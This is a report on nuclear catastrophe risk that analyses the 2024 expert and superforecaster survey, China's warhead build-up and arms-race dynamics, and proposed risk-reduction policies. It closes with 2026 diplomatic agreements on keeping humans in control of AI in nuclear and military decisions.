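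The likelihood of a nuclear catastrophe is hard to estimate because there are almost no past cases to count. Only the United States has used nuclear weapons in war, in 1945, against a country that had none. The 81 years since then rule out very high rates. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 5 percent every year, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would have been under 2 percent. At 1 percent a year it would have been 44 percent, and at 0.05 percent a year 96 percent. The record is too short to distinguish between the last two rates, although one is twenty times the other, so estimates rest mainly on judgement.

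### The 2024 survey

The largest survey of specialists on this question is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), by Williams, Karger and colleagues, most of whom work at the Forecasting Research Institute. They recruited 110 experts and 41 *superforecasters*, people who had beaten experts and intelligence analysts in forecasting tournaments. Experts needed five years of experience relevant to nuclear policy, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The typical participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires between March and August 2024. In addition, 401 members of the public answered a shorter version.

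The main question was how likely it is that, by 2045, nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

| Group | Median forecast | Range of the middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1–18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% |
| Public | 10% | 1–35% |

Over about 21 years, a 5 percent probability is roughly 0.25 percent a year, and 1 percent is roughly 0.05 percent a year. Both rates are consistent with there having been no such catastrophe since 1945. A war that kills 11 million people and one that starves billions count as the same event in the question, so the probabilities can't simply be multiplied by any one of the death tolls in the earlier sections.

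Participants also divided the risk among five pairs of opponents. On average, they gave Russia and NATO the largest share, but the differences were modest. The median estimates were 20 to 25 percent for Russia and NATO, 20 to 28 percent for the Korean Peninsula, 15 percent for India and Pakistan, and 10 to 15 percent for China and the United States. The higher figure in each range comes from experts who had chosen that pair as their field, and only 12 chose China and the United States. Taken at face value, 10 to 15 percent of a 5 percent risk means a 0.5 to 0.75 percent chance that a conflict between China and the United States will be the main cause of a catastrophe by 2045.

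The experts' answers about Taiwan suggest that China and the United States account for more than the 10 to 15 percent of the risk that experts assigned them. The median expert saw a 25 percent chance that China would invade by 2030, and said that an invasion would multiply the risk of catastrophe by 2.3, from 5 to 11.5 percent. A 25 percent chance of an 11.5 percent risk is 2.9 percentage points, more than half of the original 5. The discrepancy may partly reflect that only 36 experts estimated the effect of an invasion, and that medians from different questions need not be consistent. Experts may also have thought that a world in which China invades Taiwan would be more dangerous in general, including in Korea or Europe.

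### Why the groups differ, and what their forecasts are worth

Superforecasters thought nuclear proliferation was more likely than the experts did, but they thought every war in the survey was less likely. They gave Iran a 30 percent chance of acquiring nuclear weapons by 2030, compared with the experts' 25 percent, and any other new state a 5 percent chance, compared with 1 percent. Their median forecast for an invasion of Taiwan was 19 percent.

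Participants with high forecasts tended to cite tension between nuclear states, new military technology and the decline of arms control. Those with low forecasts pointed out that nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945, and argued that killing 10 million people would take a large exchange aimed at major cities. The experts' forecasts did not differ significantly by age or years of experience. Experts at advocacy groups tended to give higher numbers and those in government lower ones, but the samples were too small to rule out chance. People who worry about nuclear war may also be more likely to work in the field, or to answer a long survey about it.

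Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions that resolved within one to six months, and nobody has shown that this skill carries over to a rare event 20 years away. Experts know more about how a war could start, but nobody has tested that knowledge on such events either.

Earlier surveys suggest how rough these forecasts are. In 2005, the median answer among 79 security specialists was a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None happened, but a 20 percent forecast implies an 80 percent chance of no attack. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 forecasters, and its superforecasters gave a 1.8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would cut the human population by at least a tenth, or some 800 million people, by 2050. That is about 0.06 percent a year. The superforecasters surveyed in 2024 gave a slightly lower yearly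 chance of a catastrophe killing only 10 million people, although that should be more likely. The two groups were different people answering in different years, but the mismatch suggests that such forecasts could easily be several times too high or too low.

The survey is better evidence of what informed people believe and which events would change their minds. But it was conducted in English and very few participants came from East Asia, a gap that matters for China. It also predates the end of New START.

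Some of its shorter-term questions can already be scored. For example, participants predicted how many warheads FAS would estimate that particular countries had in 2026. Scoring these answers tests how well participants anticipated FAS's estimates, which may be wrong.

Newer work has looked more at how to use forecasts. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a pilot study of whether forecasting could help governments avoid nuclear war. It drew on a history of the Cuban missile crisis in which the "hawks" favoured the option most likely to get the Soviet missiles out and the "doves" the one least likely to end in nuclear war. Advisers with such different priorities could agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do. A speaker in Open Nuclear Network's *Can We Predict the Next Crisis?* described forecasts on India and Pakistan, and on Israel and Iran, that were ready within 12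 hours. Questions like these resolve quickly, so over time they could be used to identify people who are good at judging a nuclear crisis.

### Does a larger Chinese arsenal make war more likely?

Williams and colleagues asked participants how a much larger world total of warheads by 2030 would change their forecasts, but did not ask about China's arsenal on its own. Participants associated the larger total with a higher risk, though the increase was smaller than for a war between nuclear states. The weapons themselves may not cause that increase, since a world that had built thousands more warheads would probably also have worse relations between governments.

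China's build-up could plausibly make war less likely, depending on which weapons China adds. A government that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike has a reason to fire early in a crisis, and an opponent who knows this has a reason to fire even earlier. If both sides are confident that enough Chinese warheads would survive, both can wait. But CSIS expects almost none of the silo missiles to survive an attack, so China would get the most from them by launching on warning, which would give its leaders only minutes to decide. A hundred more warheads on quiet submarines would probably do more to reduce the pressure to fire early than a hundred more in desert silos.

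If Chinese leaders were sure that the United States would not dare to use nuclear weapons, they might also be more willing to blockade or invade Taiwan. Scholars call this the *stability–instability paradox*, in which two countries that feel safer from nuclear war may feel freer to fight a conventional one. Recent evidence fits the idea but doesn't prove it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan in May 2025, a rare case of conventional fighting between nuclear powers. Nuclear weapons did not prevent the fighting, which stayed conventional.

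The usual reply is that China could already deter the United States with far fewer weapons. Glaser and Fetter thought American leaders would avoid almost any action they expected to lead to the loss of even one American city. If that is right, the increase from 290 to 620 warheads should have changed little, and a decision to invade Taiwan would depend much more on the conventional military balance and on politics in Beijing and Taipei. The reply is persuasive about American behaviour, but it also depends on Chinese leaders having had the same confidence in their old force, and their decision to expand it suggests that they did not.

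The two effects might offset each other. Assuming a 25 percent chance of invasion, the experts' answers imply a risk of catastrophe of 11.5 percent if China invades, 2.8 percent if it does not, and 5 percent overall. Suppose the build-up raised the chance of invasion to 30 percent. The overall risk would rise to 5.4 percent. But if the build-up also made both sides more cautious once fighting began, and so cut the 11.5 percent by a tenth, the overall risk would be about 5.1 percent. Nobody knows the size of either effect, and a small change in one could outweigh the other.

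Another worry is a three-way arms race. Suppose the United States wanted as many warheads as Russia and China together, and Russia wanted as many as the United States and China together. The two goals are

US ≥ Russia + China

Russia ≥ US + China

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2 × China, so they can't both be met while China has any warheads, and each government would keep building. There are already signs of this pressure. According to Perry World House, American concern about China's build-up was one of the main obstacles to extending New START, along with the war in Ukraine. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) warns that the American Golden Dome missile defence could also set off a new arms race.

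However, a country can deter two opponents without matching their combined total. The United States could retaliate against both Russia and China with the about 970 warheads on its submarines, which are hard to find. Larger arsenals also don't necessarily make war more likely. The American and Soviet arsenals of the 1980s were several times larger than today's, and the two countries never fought a nuclear war, though they may have been lucky. An arms race would more clearly increase the number of people a nuclear war could kill than the likelihood of one.

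The last argument is that arming more missiles in peacetime creates more chances for mistakes, because more crews handle warheads. If each armed weapon had the same small chance of an accident, 400 would have about twelve times as many accidents as the 34 armed weapons China is estimated to have. One accidental explosion is unlikely to kill 10 million people, and the median participant in the 2024 survey would not have changed their forecast after one. Some thought it would frighten governments into taking more care. But the median expert said an *inadvertent* launch, in which a government fires because it wrongly believes it is under attack, would triple the risk.

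That danger depends much more on sensors, procedures and how long leaders have to decide than on the number of warheads. An arsenal of 300 warheads ready to launch on warning could pose a greater risk of this kind than 1,000 warheads kept almost entirely in storage. Better satellites and radars could also prevent some false alarms by giving leaders a second source to check. A move to launch on warning therefore seems more likely to affect the chance of war than growth from 620 warheads to 1,000.

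### Measures that might lower the risk

Williams and colleagues also asked about six general policies. This time they told participants to consider only the effects of each policy and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between states.

| Policy | Cut in risk, experts | Cut in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications among all nuclear states | 25% | 15% | 15% |
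| Reviews of how each state could use weapons by mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Risk assessment and a moratorium on high-risk AI in nuclear command | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| All nuclear states ratify the test-ban treaty | 10% | 5% | 6.5% |
| US president loses sole authority to order a launch | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| Treaty ending production of fissile material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | – |

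(All figures are medians.)

None of the six would directly limit how many warheads a country has. Sceptics of the communications network pointed out that some states have left existing hotlines unanswered, and that a better line would not address the reasons for a war. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the list is weighted towards restraint, and some experts think that stronger arsenals would do more to prevent a catastrophe. Ten experts considered regular high-level nuclear talks between China and the United States. Their median estimates were that the talks would cut risk by 25 percent and had a 45 percent chance of being adopted, but ten people are too few to put much weight on.

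Such talks have been hard to sustain. The two governments met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China broke off the talks in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. President Trump said he had raised "denuclearization" with President Xi in Beijing in May 2026 and received a very positive response. The Chinese foreign minister's account of the visit did not mention nuclear arms control, according to Davenport's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

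Diplomatic contacts increased in the autumn, mostly in private. American officials said in September that they had been talking quietly with China about its arsenal and the alleged 2020 nuclear test. In October, officials from the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York, but none of the governments has described the results. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), CNN reported that China had proposed mutual visits to weapons laboratories, but Chinese officials denied this.

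Two of the recent steps resemble the policies that the survey's participants liked best. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, both governments said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November NTI took former senior American officials to Beijing to discuss how to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. The American participants were outside government, and the talks fell well short of a review of either country's forces.

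The risk dialogue that Trump, Xi and Putin announced in Shenzhen has no timetable. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, The Korea Times, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### AI in nuclear command

SIPRI's 2026 account of AI in nuclear forces focuses on tools that support human decisions and the growing uncertainty they bring. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chatham House considers the agreement helpful, partly because it showed that the two countries could agree on something in this area, but wants them to also discuss how AI errors could escalate a crisis. A person making the final decision could still rely on a faulty AI warning. Perry World House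 notes that governments have readily disowned the idea of an AI that launches weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing it.

The 2026 summits went a little further. In September the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement he described covers more than nuclear weapons, but this is one American official's account of a conversation. The three-way declaration from the same day does not mention AI (full text in Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). Neither Washington nor Beijing has explained how the agreement would work.
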